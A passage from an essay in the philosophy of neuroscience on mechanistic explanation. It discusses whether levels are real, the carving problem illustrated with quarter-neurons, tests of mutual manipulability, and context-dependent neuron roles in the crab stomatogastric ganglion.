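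*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, a preprint by Joe Dewhurst and Alistair Isaac, argues that nobody can consistently hold both views. The paper appeared in *Erkenntnis* the following year as *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism* (Dewhurst and Isaac 2021). The published version has a different central argument and no longer makes the case against Craver in particular, or against perspectivalism.

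The levels in dispute are local to particular mechanisms. Almost no mechanist now thinks that all of nature is stacked in layers from particles up to societies, and Craver thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a sodium ion in one brain mechanism is on the same level as a sodium ion in the retina. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology*, no general definition of levels has won wide acceptance, and some authors doubt that the notion is useful at all.

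Dewhurst and Isaac rely on Craver and Bechtel's 2007 principle that causes operate only between things on the same level. When light strikes the eye, it changes a pigment in the cone cells. On this principle, the change in the pigment does not cause the eye to turn light into nerve signals, because it is part of how the eye does so. Light, the eye and the brain interact on one level, and the pigment is a component of the eye on a lower level.

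The argument in the preprint then goes as follows:

1. To give a component a role, one has to say which inputs affect it and which outputs it produces, as far as these matter to the function to be explained.
2. Things that interact in these ways are on the same level, by the principle about causes.
3. One finds the level below by asking how each component performs its role, and the level above by asking what the components do together. The function assigned at one level therefore determines the components at the next.
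4. A different function makes different interactions matter, and so may put the same things on different levels.
5. If functions are perspectival, then levels are too.

One might object to the third step that people can often see a thing's parts before they know what it does. A grandfather clock seems to have gears, weights, a face and a cabinet, even to someone who has no idea what it is for. Dewhurst and Isaac reply that one could equally divide the clock into left and right halves, or into wood and metal, and that in a mechanistic explanation the function makes one division more relevant than another.

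This reply shows that function affects the choice of parts, but not that function alone determines it. An engineer who had never seen a clock could still discover that a gear turns as one rigid piece, while the left half of the clock does not.

Even if all five steps are right, levels might still be real. The hierarchies for different functions could fit inside one another, as a street map fits inside a map of the whole country. Craver seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of "multiple nested decompositions". But the hierarchies could not fit together this way in a system where two things are on the same level for one function and on different levels for another.

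### Neurons and their electric fields

Dewhurst and Isaac think the brain has such a case. Neurons mostly affect one another at synapses, where the sending neuron releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. But active neurons also generate an electromagnetic field, which can alter when another neuron fires. This influence is called ephaptic coupling.

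Experimenters demonstrated ephaptic coupling in the 1940s. It plays a part in trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder in which nerve fibres that have lost their insulation disturb one another. Its role in healthy brains is less certain. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues cut through tissue from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, so that no synapse could carry a signal across the cut. Slow waves of activity still crossed it, and a computer model showed how an electric field could have carried them.

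Suppose one neuron, P, sends signals through a synapse to another, Q. If the function to be explained is synaptic transmission, P and Q interact, so they are on the same level. If the function is ephaptic coupling, Q interacts with the field, E, so Q and E are on the same level. Dewhurst and Isaac hold that the activity of many neurons constitutes E, which is on a higher level than those neurons. If P is one of them, it is a level below E and therefore also a level below Q.

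They turn this into a formal test. The family of a thing x, written F(x), contains everything that is part of x or that x is part of, through any number of steps. Its peer group, [x], contains x itself and everything that a chain of interactions connects to it. Realism about levels then requires that

F(x) ∩ [x] = ∅ for every x,

which means that nothing is both in a thing's family and in its peer group. The table applies the test to P, counting only P, Q and E.

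| Interactions that count | Family of P | Peer group of P | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic (P with Q) | E | P, Q | Nothing |
| Ephaptic (E with Q) | E | P | Nothing |
| Both | E | P, Q, E | E |

The explanations pass individually but not jointly, because P is connected to Q, Q is connected to E, and P is also part of E.

Dewhurst and Isaac consider a weaker test that counts only direct links, and reject it. P, Q and E would pass this test, because P is directly part of E but directly interacts only with Q. Passing would do little to support realism about levels, because Q would have to share a level with both P and E, although P is part of E. If Q helps to generate the field that acts on it, P, Q and E fail even the weaker test.

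The example depends heavily on the claim that neurons are parts of the field. Dewhurst and Isaac argue that the field depends on the neurons' collective behaviour and is not just the aggregate of what each neuron does. But it is at least as natural to say that neurons cause the field, as a current in a wire causes a magnetic field around it. On that description, P affects E and E affects Q, all three could be on one level, and no hierarchies cross. Fields from separate sources also add together, which makes it harder to see the total field as more than the sum of the contributions. The general argument could hold without this example, but it is the only one Dewhurst and Isaac work out in detail, although they suspect that crossing hierarchies are common.

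If the preprint is right, Craver has two options. One is to keep the claim that the hierarchy is real and give up perspectivalism, by finding something other than the explainer's interests to determine functions. Natural selection might determine them. If it favoured synapses for passing on signals and never favoured ephaptic coupling for anything, the synaptic hierarchy would be the true one. But selection can favour more than one effect, as it presumably did with the pancreas, and if the slow waves in the hippocampus turn out to help memory, it may have favoured both synaptic signalling and ephaptic coupling.

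The other option is to keep perspectivalism and accept a more limited realism, in which neurons, fields, their interactions and the relation of part to whole are all real, but their arrangement into levels is not. The two authors disagree about which option to take. One began looking for a weaker structure to be a realist about, and the other resumed the search for real functions.

### What a choice of function leaves alone

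In 2018, Lena Kästner proposed a thoroughly perspectival account of mechanistic explanation. Kästner called the account "metaphysically neutral", meaning that one can accept it and remain a full realist about mechanisms.

Whether this is right depends on how strongly an explanation depends on the explainer's perspective. Lee and Dewhurst (2021) distinguish several senses in which mechanistic explanation might be perspectival, and assess how strong a dependence each implies. Choosing what to explain involves a fairly weak dependence, since a neuroscientist who studies synapses rather than fields does not change what any neuron does. Assigning functions involves a stronger one if, as Craver thinks, no fact about the system makes one assignment correct. In that case, even calling a heart attack a malfunction relies on a standard that comes from the explainer.

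The ephaptic example involves only the weaker kind. "Same level with respect to synaptic transmission" is relative, like "north of London", but not subjective. Kästner's neutrality is defensible if levels are relative in this way, but not if a neuron's level is supposed to be fixed regardless of what anyone is explaining.

This also exposes a gap in the preprint. It defines realism about levels as the view that there is a fact about a mechanism's hierarchy once the mechanism has been specified. Synaptic transmission and ephaptic coupling have different mechanisms, so a realist of this kind could accept that each has its own real hierarchy.

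The published paper closes the gap by taking a single phenomenon as the function to be explained, the firing of a particular neuron as part of a computation in the brain. Synapses and fields may both contribute to this firing at the same time and through the same neurons, so a full explanation may have to include both. The levels then cross within a single explanation, and the realist can't separate them by assigning them to different functions. Saying that functions are real doesn't help either, because both kinds of influence would serve the same one.

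Dewhurst and Isaac contrast this with brain surgery on a patient who is awake. The surgeon talks to the patient to check that speech is unharmed, so in the conversation their brains seem to be on the same level. But the surgeon's brain is also guiding a scalpel through the patient's brain tissue, which puts the brains on very different levels. Dewhurst and Isaac don't count this against local realism, because the conversation tests normal speech while any effect of the scalpel on speech is a disruption, and these call for different functional analyses.

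They accept that the same reasoning would undermine their own example if ephaptic coupling mattered only in disease. The published argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that electric fields contribute to normal computation, which neuroscientists have not settled.

If the hierarchies do cross, realists about mechanisms could look for a principled way to rank them, or for a looser relation between parts and causes that still counts as a mechanism. They could also give up the idea that mechanisms are a special class of structures in the world, but still believe what successful mechanistic explanations say about particular causes. This last position gives up less than it may seem to, because a doctor can still treat a blocked artery without knowing whether the circulatory system has one true set of levels.

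### Robustness

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, asks what makes scientists trust that something is real. He answers that it should be robust, meaning that they can detect, measure, derive or produce it in several independent ways. Part of his reasoning is arithmetic. If three methods each mislead one time in five, and their failures are independent, all three will mislead together only one time in 125. But if a hidden flaw makes them all fail at once, using three methods is no better than using one.

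Hidden flaws of this kind do occur. Wimsatt's example from psychology is the agreement among IQ tests, which is weaker confirmation than it looks because the designers of newer tests chose questions partly for their agreement with older tests.

Microscopists once thought they had found a new structure inside bacterial cells, the mesosome, which appeared under various treatments. But its size and number varied with the method of preparation in ways that made no sense for a real part of a cell. By the mid-1980s, researchers knew how to produce or avoid mesosomes, and had strong evidence that they were folds in the membrane caused by the preparation itself. Biologists had also suspected that the Golgi apparatus was an artifact of preparation, but it came to be accepted as real.

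Some things in crossing decompositions are more robust than others. Neurons are very robust, since researchers can see them under a microscope, record from them, stimulate them and destroy them, and they appear in both the synaptic and the ephaptic explanation. The claim that P and Q are on the same level is much less robust, because it holds in only one of those explanations. This supports the preprint's more limited realism, which keeps neurons and their interactions but gives up a single set of levels. Wimsatt goes further and thinks that levels and perspectives can also be robust.

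Robustness comes in degrees, so one need not accept or reject a whole decomposition at once. Granite's parts are all highly robust because nearly every method finds the same grains. A fruit fly has fewer boundaries that different methods agree on, but it has some, such as the cell membrane, which is visible under a microscope, separates different chemicals, and maintains a difference in voltage. A region that guided the fly's development may have no such boundary in the adult, but that is not a reason to dismiss it. Researchers would have to look for independent evidence of it at the stage when it was active.

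Wimsatt argues in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* that a real object can be detected in many ways because it has many properties. These ways need not come from different functions. For instance, the three experiments on the worm's touch neuron all concern the worm's retreat, so even when they agree, they do not make the neuron a component of the egg-laying mechanism.

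## Why the function alone does not fix where one part ends

The experiments on the worm's touch neuron can show that it contributes to the worm's retreat, but not why the whole neuron should count as a part, rather than its front half or the neuron and its neighbour together. Even after choosing one function to explain, a biologist can divide the animal in many ways, and more than one of them may correctly explain how the touch leads to the retreat.

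### Quarter-neurons

In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) describes the carving problem, which is to find a principle that separates good ways of dividing a mechanism from bad ones. The example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter, a chemical signal, at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other, and not otherwise.

In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter binds to receptors in the membrane of a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals. These receptors are also channels, and binding opens them. Sodium ions rush in and change the voltage across the membrane nearby, which opens a second kind of channel and lets in more sodium. The voltage change spreads along the neuron this way to the far end, the axon terminal. Calcium channels open there, calcium enters, and vesicles, small packets of neurotransmitter,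 fuse with the membrane and release their contents.

A rival model divides the neuron crosswise into four chunks, each covering about a quarter of the distance from the dendrites to the axon terminal. Each chunk has at least two states, resting and active. Neurotransmitter activates the first chunk, which activates the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitter.

Everything in the rival quarter-neuron model is true. Its several parts affect one another in an organised way and together lead from the input to the output. The causes it cites are also real, unlike in another model that Franklin-Hall considers, which cites a slight vibration of the membrane when neurotransmitter binds. That vibration always comes before the release but does nothing to produce it. Yet the quarter-neuron model seems to explain almost nothing. One could just as well divide the neuron into fifths,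 and could write such a model for any mechanism without learning much about it.

Cummins's standard for worthwhile analyses accounts for some of this, because a quarter-neuron does much the same thing as a neuron, receiving a signal at one end and passing it on at the other. But the standard doesn't determine where the boundaries should go. Suppose someone counted the receptors and the calcium channels as one part, and the sodium channels and the vesicles as another. The first part would start the disturbance, the second would spread it, the first would then let in calcium, and the second would release the neurotransmitter. These capacities differ from the neuron's and need a good deal of organisation, but no biologist would call either collection a single part.

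The quarter-neuron model may explain something, because it shows that the signal travels in stages, so a block halfway along would prevent the release. Someone who wanted to find out where a damaged neuron fails might prefer it to the textbook model. But biologists who want to know how a healthy neuron responds clearly prefer a model that divides the neuron into channels and vesicles, and the carving problem is to explain why they are right.

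### Detection, manipulation and plausibility

Craver listed several features of good parts in 2007, and Franklin-Hall checks whether quarter-neurons have them.

Good parts should be robust, meaning detectable in several independent ways, but no device detects that something is a part. An electron micrograph of a cell records roughly how dense the material is at each point, and the researcher decides which patches make up one component. One could instead require that devices detect a part's properties, but this would not exclude a quarter of a neuron, whose properties ordinary laboratory instruments can measure as well as those of an ion channel.

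Scientists should also be able to manipulate a good part to change something else. This idea comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that if scientists can spray a theoretical entity, it is real. An experimenter can easily manipulate one chunk of a neuron in a way that affects the next.

A good part should also be physiologically plausible, meaning it exists in the normal system and not only in disease or under contrived laboratory conditions. This criterion does not rule out arbitrary parts such as the first quarter of a neuron, since every healthy neuron has one.

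Craver offered these requirements partly to tell real parts from fictional ones, and the plausibility requirement would exclude artefacts such as the bacterial mesosome. Quarter-neurons meet the requirements because they are real, and if anything is wrong with them, it is where their boundaries are drawn.

### How stable must a part be?

Craver's remaining requirement is that a component have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall thinks this is the most promising of the four, but it is hard to say how stable the cluster must be.

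Nearly any piece of a system qualifies as a part if parts need only some stable properties, but only the basic constituents of physics qualify if parts need the most stable properties available. The parts biologists usually pick out are fragile by comparison. Many proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and cell membranes break up under unusual pressures.

Franklin-Hall therefore constructs an intermediate standard on the mechanists' behalf. Under this standard, a part is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if the properties of the part that underpin the behaviour are stable in at least all the conditions in which the behaviour itself is stable. If this standard worked, the function to be explained would determine the boundaries of the parts as well as their relevance.

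A part has to keep working in every condition where the behaviour it explains persists. A neuron, for example, responds to neurotransmitter over a range of temperatures and ion concentrations. If the receptor channels lost their shape and no longer opened in some of these conditions, but the neuron still released neurotransmitter, the opening of those channels could not explain the release in those conditions.

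The standard concerns only the properties that underpin the behaviour, and for the second quarter of the neuron the relevant property is just that it becomes active when the first quarter does. A quarter-neuron can therefore meet the standard even though it is large and changes in some way whenever anything inside it changes, which makes its properties seem much less stable than those of a single protein.

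Each quarter's ability to pass on the signal is as stable as the standard requires. The signal can't get from the dendrites to the axon terminal without going through all four quarters, so under any conditions in which the whole neuron still responds, each quarter must be passing it on. The same is true of fifths, or of slices of unequal length.

Some genuine parts may be less stable than the behaviour they help produce. If a neuron had two kinds of channel and either could stand in for the other, the neuron would keep responding after one kind failed, so neither kind would be as stable as the neuron's behaviour. Franklin-Hall acknowledges that backups complicate the standard, but doesn't think they rule out every link between the stability of the parts and the stability of the whole.

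Mechanists could exclude the property "becomes active when the first quarter does" as artificial, but they would then need a theory of good properties to have a theory of good parts. Franklin-Hall finds no such theory in their work.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver's best-known test looks at how a part and the whole affect each other. In Franklin-Hall's statement of it, a part is a component of the mechanism for a behaviour if two conditions hold:

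- Intervening to change the component can change the behaviour of the mechanism as a whole.
- Intervening to change the behaviour as a whole can change the behaviour of the component.

Both conditions are ambiguous. Changing a component might mean changing its input, as when an experimenter applies neurotransmitter to a receptor channel. It might also mean changing how the component responds to input, for example by altering the channel so that it no longer opens. Likewise, a change in the whole might be a different output on one occasion or a different relation between inputs and outputs.

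The second condition could be trivial. Changing a part can change what the whole does, and if that counts as intervening on the whole, every part that makes any difference will satisfy it. Franklin-Hall therefore follows Craver's suggestion and takes "intervening on the whole" to mean setting the mechanism's input so that it will produce the output of interest. This gives three precise tests, two for the first condition and one for the second.

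| Test | Receptor channels | Second quarter of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the part's input changes the whole's output | Apply neurotransmitter to the channels, and the neuron releases its own | Send a signal into the second quarter, and the neuron releases neurotransmitter |
| Changing how the part responds changes how the whole responds | Stop the channels from opening, and the neuron no longer responds | Stop the second quarter from passing signals on, and the neuron no longer responds |
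| Changing the whole's input changes the part's output | Expose the dendrites to neurotransmitter, and the channels let in sodium | Expose the dendrites to neurotransmitter, and the second quarter activates the third |

The quarter-neuron passes all three tests, so it doesn't matter which reading of the first condition is best.

The membrane's vibration would fail the mutual manipulability test, because suppressing it would leave the release unchanged. Craver used the test to argue that the extra blood flow in a busy brain region is not part of the mechanism for the task a person is performing, since preventing the increase would not stop the person from performing it. The test therefore distinguishes contributors from side effects, but it can't determine how much to group into one component, because whatever contributes to a behaviour still contributes when grouped with its neighbours.

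### Leaving it to the scientists

One could stop looking for a principle and say that the good parts are the ones scientists use. Neuroscientists talk about channels and vesicles, not quarter-neurons. The mechanists Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver came close to this view in 2000, when they wrote that components are whatever a scientist, research group or field accepts as relatively fundamental or unproblematic for its purposes.

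Franklin-Hall compares this with defining a species as any group of organisms that taxonomists recognise as a species. The definition might pick out the right groups, but it would not explain what taxonomists are trying to get right. Defining parts by what scientists recognise also makes it hard to see how a whole field could be mistaken about them, as microscopists were about the mesosome. And since scientists only partly agree on how to divide systems, even within a subdiscipline, telling them to use the parts that scientists use would not help them resolve their disagreements.

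Scientific practice is still good evidence. If neuroscientists have found channels more useful than quarter-neurons for decades, something about channels probably makes them more useful. Franklin-Hall complains that mechanists have mostly taken this success for granted instead of explaining it.

### Later versions of the test

Since 2016, philosophers have revised mutual manipulability mainly because of a different objection. Craver had borrowed the idea of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, where an ideal intervention on one thing may affect a second only by way of the first. But nobody can change what a whole does without changing what some of its parts do, because the parts' activities make up the activity of the whole. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter therefore argued in 2016 that the second condition requires an impossible experiment.

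In 2021, Craver and colleagues replied by treating a mechanism as a process that runs from an input to an output. Tapping the worm's head changes the input, and the touch neuron's activity comes later, so the experiment tests an ordinary causal relation between two separate events. This is close to Franklin-Hall's reading of the condition. Stimulating, disabling and recording from a part, with the same kind and range of activity required across the three experiments, now test whether the part lies causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues define a component as a part that does.

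A quarter-neuron lies causally between the arrival of neurotransmitter at the dendrites and its release at the terminal. One can stimulate it, disable it or record from it, and the same activity can occur each time, so it passes the revised test, as it passed the old one. Craver and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they set aside the question of how to identify entities and tell them apart.

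Tests of relevance can remove whatever in a quarter-neuron plays no role in the release, but they don't determine how to group what remains. Suppose the first quarter consists of only the relevant channels, ions and stretches of membrane in the first quarter of the neuron's length, and the other quarters are trimmed in the same way. The trimmed quarters contain just what the textbook model mentions, and they are still quarters, so irrelevant content is no longer a reason to reject them.

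The revised test also misses some genuine components. Craver and colleagues give the example of a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place. The bicycle won't go without it, but one can't drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, because the bracket doesn't do anything that one could stimulate. Similarly, removing one of two healthy kidneys doesn't change the concentration of the blood unless the body is under strain. Craver and colleagues therefore claim only that anything that passes the test is a component, not that every component will pass.

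Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that such a test can never show that something is *not* a component, so it can't be used to identify explanations that cite parts that don't belong. They also find the meaning of "causally between" unclear. If it means lying on a causal path from input to output, the bracket isn't between pedalling and moving, since pedalling doesn't affect it. If it also covers standing conditions such as the bracket, gravity and mild weather also seem to count as components of cycling.

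Their own definition gives conditions for being a component and for not being one. It relies on the fact that nothing can change the behaviour of a whole without changing some of its parts, which caused trouble for Craver's original test. The components are the members of any set of activities within the whole that meets two conditions. First, every cause that changes the behaviour of the whole must also change at least one member of the set, however many further causes researchers bring into the analysis. Second, the set must have no superfluous members. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps as members of different sets, and the bracket doesn't.

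Quarter-neurons seem to qualify too. Suppose four variables represent whether each quarter can pass a signal on. Anything that takes away the neuron's ability to respond must disable at least one quarter. None of the four is superfluous, because a toxin that acted on one quarter alone would stop the neuron from responding and leave the other three unchanged. The textbook parts may also form a suitable set, but this doesn't exclude the quarters, since the definition requires only that some suitable set exist. Baumgartner and Casini also take it for granted which things are parts of which. They count anything that occupies a region inside the whole as a part, which includes quarter-neurons as well as channels.

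Kaiser reviews another proposal, which adapts the philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause. It says that a component can't produce the behaviour alone but is a necessary part of a group that can, though a different group might also have produced it. Each quarter-neuron meets this definition.

### Boundaries from outside the function

Kaiser also discusses whether mechanisms have real boundaries. A realist can say that once scientists have specified a phenomenon well enough, the facts determine what belongs to its mechanism. William Bechtel holds that scientists impose the boundaries as a useful idealisation. If so, the world would contain only loose entities and activities, which Kaiser finds implausible. This dispute is about the outer boundary, between what belongs to a mechanism and what doesn't. The textbook parts and the trimmed quarters have the same outer boundary and differ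 only in how they divide what is inside it, so a realist who is right about the outer boundary still has to solve the carving problem.

Natural boundaries such as membranes and skins might help settle where a part ends. Kaiser doubts that they mark the limits of a mechanism, because mechanisms often cross them. For example, the neurotransmitter that makes a muscle fibre contract comes from outside the fibre's membrane. Natural boundaries are more helpful for dividing up the inside of a mechanism. A channel is a protein with a definite edge, whereas nothing in the neuron marks where the first quarter ends. Franklin-Hall considers whether instruments can detect parts and their properties. Instruments can also detect edges, and different methods could agree on the edge of a protein while finding none at the quarter mark. However, some good parts have no edge, such as the concentration of ions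 outside the cell, which the textbook model also cites.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms looks to Simon's idea of near-decomposability for a principle that settles whether something is one part or two. Algorithms can now find clusters of strongly interacting items in a network of a system's causes. The atoms of a channel protein form such a cluster because they are bound much more tightly to each other than to the surrounding membrane. But if a neuron is divided into quarters, two neighbouring strips on either side of a dividing line interact about as strongly as two neighbouring strips within a quarter, so no cluster ends at that line.

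Simon expected to find clusters in living things, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One builds watches from stable subassemblies and loses only the current subassembly at each interruption, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Similarly, an organism made of separable units can survive damage to one unit, and evolution can change one unit without disrupting the rest.

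According to the encyclopedia entry, someone who cuts across the clusters will probably struggle to find simple generalisations about the resulting parts. This is true of a cut through the middle of a channel, because it is hardly possible to describe what one half does without describing the other. It is less true of quarter-neurons, which fit the very simple generalisation that each becomes active when the one before it does. The objection to the quarter mark is that moving it slightly along the neuron would not change the explanation.

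Mutual manipulability and its successors show which parts are relevant to a function but not where those parts end, and clustering has the opposite weakness. Kaiser points out that interactions are hard to compare in strength, that researchers have to choose a cut-off, and that strong interaction doesn't distinguish components from background conditions or side effects. A tightly bound protein that digests waste is as good a cluster as a channel, but it may have nothing to do with releasing neurotransmitter. A researcher can use both methods by first looking for clusters and then testing which of them contribute to the function. This would exclude quarter-neurons as well as the waste-digesting protein, but the boundaries would come from facts about the neuron that aren't in the description of the function.

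Clusters also come inside other clusters, as atoms do in proteins and proteins in vesicles, so one still has to choose how finely to divide the system. Researchers who divide a neural network into circuits face the same choice. A model of every atom in the neuron would be true and causal, and its parts would be as natural as any. Many mechanists recommend the parts just below the behaviour in question, but Franklin-Hall points out that "just below" has no clear meaning until one knows which parts are good ones. It is also unclear why one should stop there, since if describing the neuron's parts improves the explanation, describing the parts of its channels should improve it further.

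Franklin-Hall thinks the mechanists' most promising answer is that explanations should cite only what makes a difference, though she has criticised this answer elsewhere. Many arrangements of atoms make a channel that opens when neurotransmitter binds. Which arrangement a neuron has may not affect whether it responds, but it may affect how many milliseconds the response takes. If so, how finely one should divide the neuron into parts depends on whether one wants to explain that it responds or exactly when it does, and a more precise description of the function calls for smaller parts.

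## Parts that change their role from one task to another

The stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls a crab's stomach muscles, has so few neurons that physiologists can recognise the same ones in every crab and seldom have to argue about where one part ends. But they can't give each neuron a single role, because some neurons do different things depending on the chemicals around them.

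This goes further than the two-unit network, where only the readout changed. In the crab, the activity of the part changes as well.

### Two rhythms from one ganglion

The ganglion has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species (Otopalik, Lane and colleagues, 2017, *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*). It keeps working in a dish of chilled saline, where experimenters can record the signals that would normally reach the muscles.

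These signals follow two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which filters chewed food and moves it towards the gut, repeats about once a second and runs all the time. The gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach, needs a trigger, such as a signal from the senses. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (Powell, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) reports gastric mill cycles of 6 to 10 seconds, but in other experiments they last up to about 20 seconds.

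The pyloric rhythm comes from a pacemaker neuron, AB, which fires in regular bursts, and electrical junctions make two PD neurons burst along with it. The usual gastric mill rhythm instead comes from two neurons, LG and Int1, that inhibit each other, so one is quiet while the other fires.

AB also inhibits Int1, which briefly frees LG to fire. LG therefore tends to start its bursts at a fixed point in the pyloric cycle, and one gastric mill cycle tends to last a whole number of pyloric cycles. Powell and colleagues warmed ten ganglia from 7 to 21°C. Both rhythms roughly doubled in speed for every ten degrees, and the whole-number relation persisted. With the pacemaker silenced, they could still trigger a gastric mill rhythm in all nine ganglia they tried at 11 and 15°C, but only in some at higher temperatures. At 11 and 15°C, AB is therefore a component in explaining how the two rhythms stay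 coordinated, but it is not needed to produce the gastric mill rhythm.

In the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*, 22 of the 26 neurons take part in one or both rhythms, as Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) note in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*. Neither their wiring nor the muscles they control divides these neurons into two groups. Electrical junctions join some neurons that fire in different rhythms. The two LPG neurons, for example, control muscles that pull back the side teeth but usually fire in the pyloric rhythm, because electrical junctions connect them to the pacemaker.

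Neuromodulators, substances that alter how readily neurons fire or how strongly they affect one another, can change which rhythm a neuron joins. One of them, a small protein fragment called Gly¹-SIFamide, makes the LPG neuron more excitable, strengthens its rebound after inhibition, and makes its firing slow less during a burst. LPG can then produce long bursts at the pace of the gastric mill rhythm without a signal from any other neuron, while still producing short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm.

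The table compares this version of the gastric mill rhythm with the one that experimenters get by stimulating a sensory pathway.

| Neuron | Rhythm set off by a sensory pathway | Rhythm under Gly¹-SIFamide |
|---|---|---|
| AB and PD | Set the pyloric beat | Set the pyloric beat |
| LG | Bursts at the gastric mill's pace | Bursts at the gastric mill's pace |
| LPG | Short bursts on the pyloric beat | Short pyloric bursts and long gastric mill bursts |
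| IC | Short bursts on the pyloric beat | Short pyloric bursts and long gastric mill bursts |
| GM | Bursts at the gastric mill's pace | Takes no part |

Powell and colleagues count ten known ways of generating the gastric mill rhythm, and all but two produce distinct patterns of activity. The description "the gastric mill rhythm" is therefore too coarse to determine which parts count as components.

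### What the LPG neuron contributes

In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024) studied how the gastric mill rhythm affects the pyloric rhythm under this peptide. They cut the nerves that bring other modulators to the ganglion and bathed it in the peptide. They also silenced the LP neuron throughout, because in a living crab the cell that releases the peptide also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP.

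The peptide made the pyloric rhythm uneven. In one ganglion, the cycle averaged about 1.6 seconds both before the experimenters cut the nerves and under the peptide, but its standard deviation rose from about 0.03 to about 0.35 seconds. Across 19 ganglia, the standard deviation rose from 3% of the average cycle to 29%. Cycles were shorter than the baseline during LPG's long bursts, longer during IC's long bursts, and in between when no gastric mill neuron was active.

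To find out which neurons were responsible for the variability, the experimenters first silenced them with an electric current. Silencing IC reduced the variability from 30% to 9%. Silencing LG also reduced it, but almost stopped IC from producing long bursts. Silencing IC left LG's activity unchanged, so LG seems to matter only because it enables IC to burst.

The experimenters needed another method for LPG, because a current injected into it could spread through the electrical junctions to the pacemaker. They killed both LPG neurons by filling them with a fluorescent dye and shining light on them. In nine ganglia, the variability fell from 30% to 11%. As expected, the short cycles disappeared, but so did nearly all the long ones. This was surprising because IC seemed to cause the long cycles, and it still produced about 68 long bursts in 20 minutes, compared with 69 before. It also fired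 at about the same rate during those bursts.

Gnanabharathi and colleagues conclude that IC slows the pyloric rhythm mainly by inhibiting LPG, which then slows the pacemaker through the electrical junctions. When LPG produces a long burst of its own, current through the same junctions speeds the pacemaker up. So LPG has two roles within a single gastric mill cycle, passing on inhibition and speeding up the rhythm by its own activity, even though the peptide is present throughout.

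Killing LPG showed that both effects need it, but how it produces them was inferred partly by ruling out alternatives, because the experimenters could not block the electrical junctions alone. A few long cycles remained in some ganglia, so IC may also have a weak direct effect on the pacemaker. The pyloric rhythm continued without LPG. LPG therefore counts as a component when explaining how the rhythm's speed varies, but this experiment gives no reason to think the rhythm itself requires it.

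A crab's feeding state also affects how often the gastric mill rhythm appears, but not which neurons take part in it. Fickling and colleagues applied a low dose of the peptide, dissolved either in saline or in blood from other crabs, and divided the recordings into 200-second segments. The full rhythm appeared in 9% of the segments with saline, 55% with blood from unfed crabs, and 86% with blood from crabs that had eaten an hour earlier. The blood contained no detectable Gly¹-SIFamide, so other hormones probably made the added peptide more effective. GM did not take part in any of the three conditions, and neither did MG, another neuron that is active in some other versions of the rhythm.

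### The inference from context to holism

Some philosophers think that parts like these defeat decomposition. Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013, and Charles Rathkopf in 2018, that many complex systems need a different kind of explanation. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls them holists and sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can be decomposed only if each of its parts has a function of its own, which one can describe largely without mentioning the rest.
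2. In a complex system, what a part does depends on its context, on its continuing interactions with other parts, and on the shape of the whole network.
3. So complex systems cannot be decomposed, and explanations that rely on decomposing them fail.

Rathkopf would explain such systems by features of the whole network. One is betweenness centrality, the proportion of shortest routes between other points that pass through a given point, which researchers have used to explain traffic patterns. Another is the combination of tight local clusters with short routes across the network, which helps explain how fast a disease spreads. Rathkopf holds that large interactive systems are not even nearly decomposable, so one can't work out what each subsystem does alone and then put the results together.

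The holists don't deny that brains have parts, or that decomposition works for some behaviours. They have a good case for some functions. For example, we may be able to explain how quickly an infection spreads through a city without knowing what any particular resident does differently from the others. The dispute is about behaviours such as remembering or deciding, for which neuroscientists try to assign different roles to different brain areas.

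Burnston accepts that complexity is widespread but denies that decomposition requires such self-contained parts. Only atomism requires them, and it combines two principles. The first, intrinsicality, is that one can specify a part's function with limited reference to the system around it. The second, priority, is that the intrinsic functions of the parts explain what the system does, and not the other way round.

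The word "limited" allows for background conditions. A muscle fibre can't move a hand unless there is a hand and a nerve signal arrives, but an atomist can still say that the fibre's function is to move the hand. If atomism is right, changes in the background may stop a part from working but can't give it a different function.

LPG breaks this rule. Whether its long bursts speed up the pyloric rhythm depends on its junctions with the pacemaker, and whether it slows the rhythm down depends on what IC is doing. An atomist could reply that LPG has one intrinsic function, which is to follow the pacemaker and, when the peptide is present, to produce long bursts as well. That may be true of the neuron, but it doesn't give the neuron's role. Burnston makes a similar argument about parts in general. Even if studying a part alone revealed several functions, one would have to look at the rest of the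 system to say when it performs each.

### Decomposing within a context

Burnston instead proposes contextualism, the view that a part's function can change with context while decomposition remains possible within each context. On this view, decomposing a brain requires being able to say what each part does in a given context. It also requires that the functions of different parts vary in different ways as the context changes.

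The main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists long described as processing motion. Its cells also respond to depth, even when nothing is moving, and stimulating them can change a monkey's judgements of depth. Because 94% of its cells respond to both motion and depth, MT can't be divided into a part for each, and the same tissue has to appear in the decompositions for both tasks.

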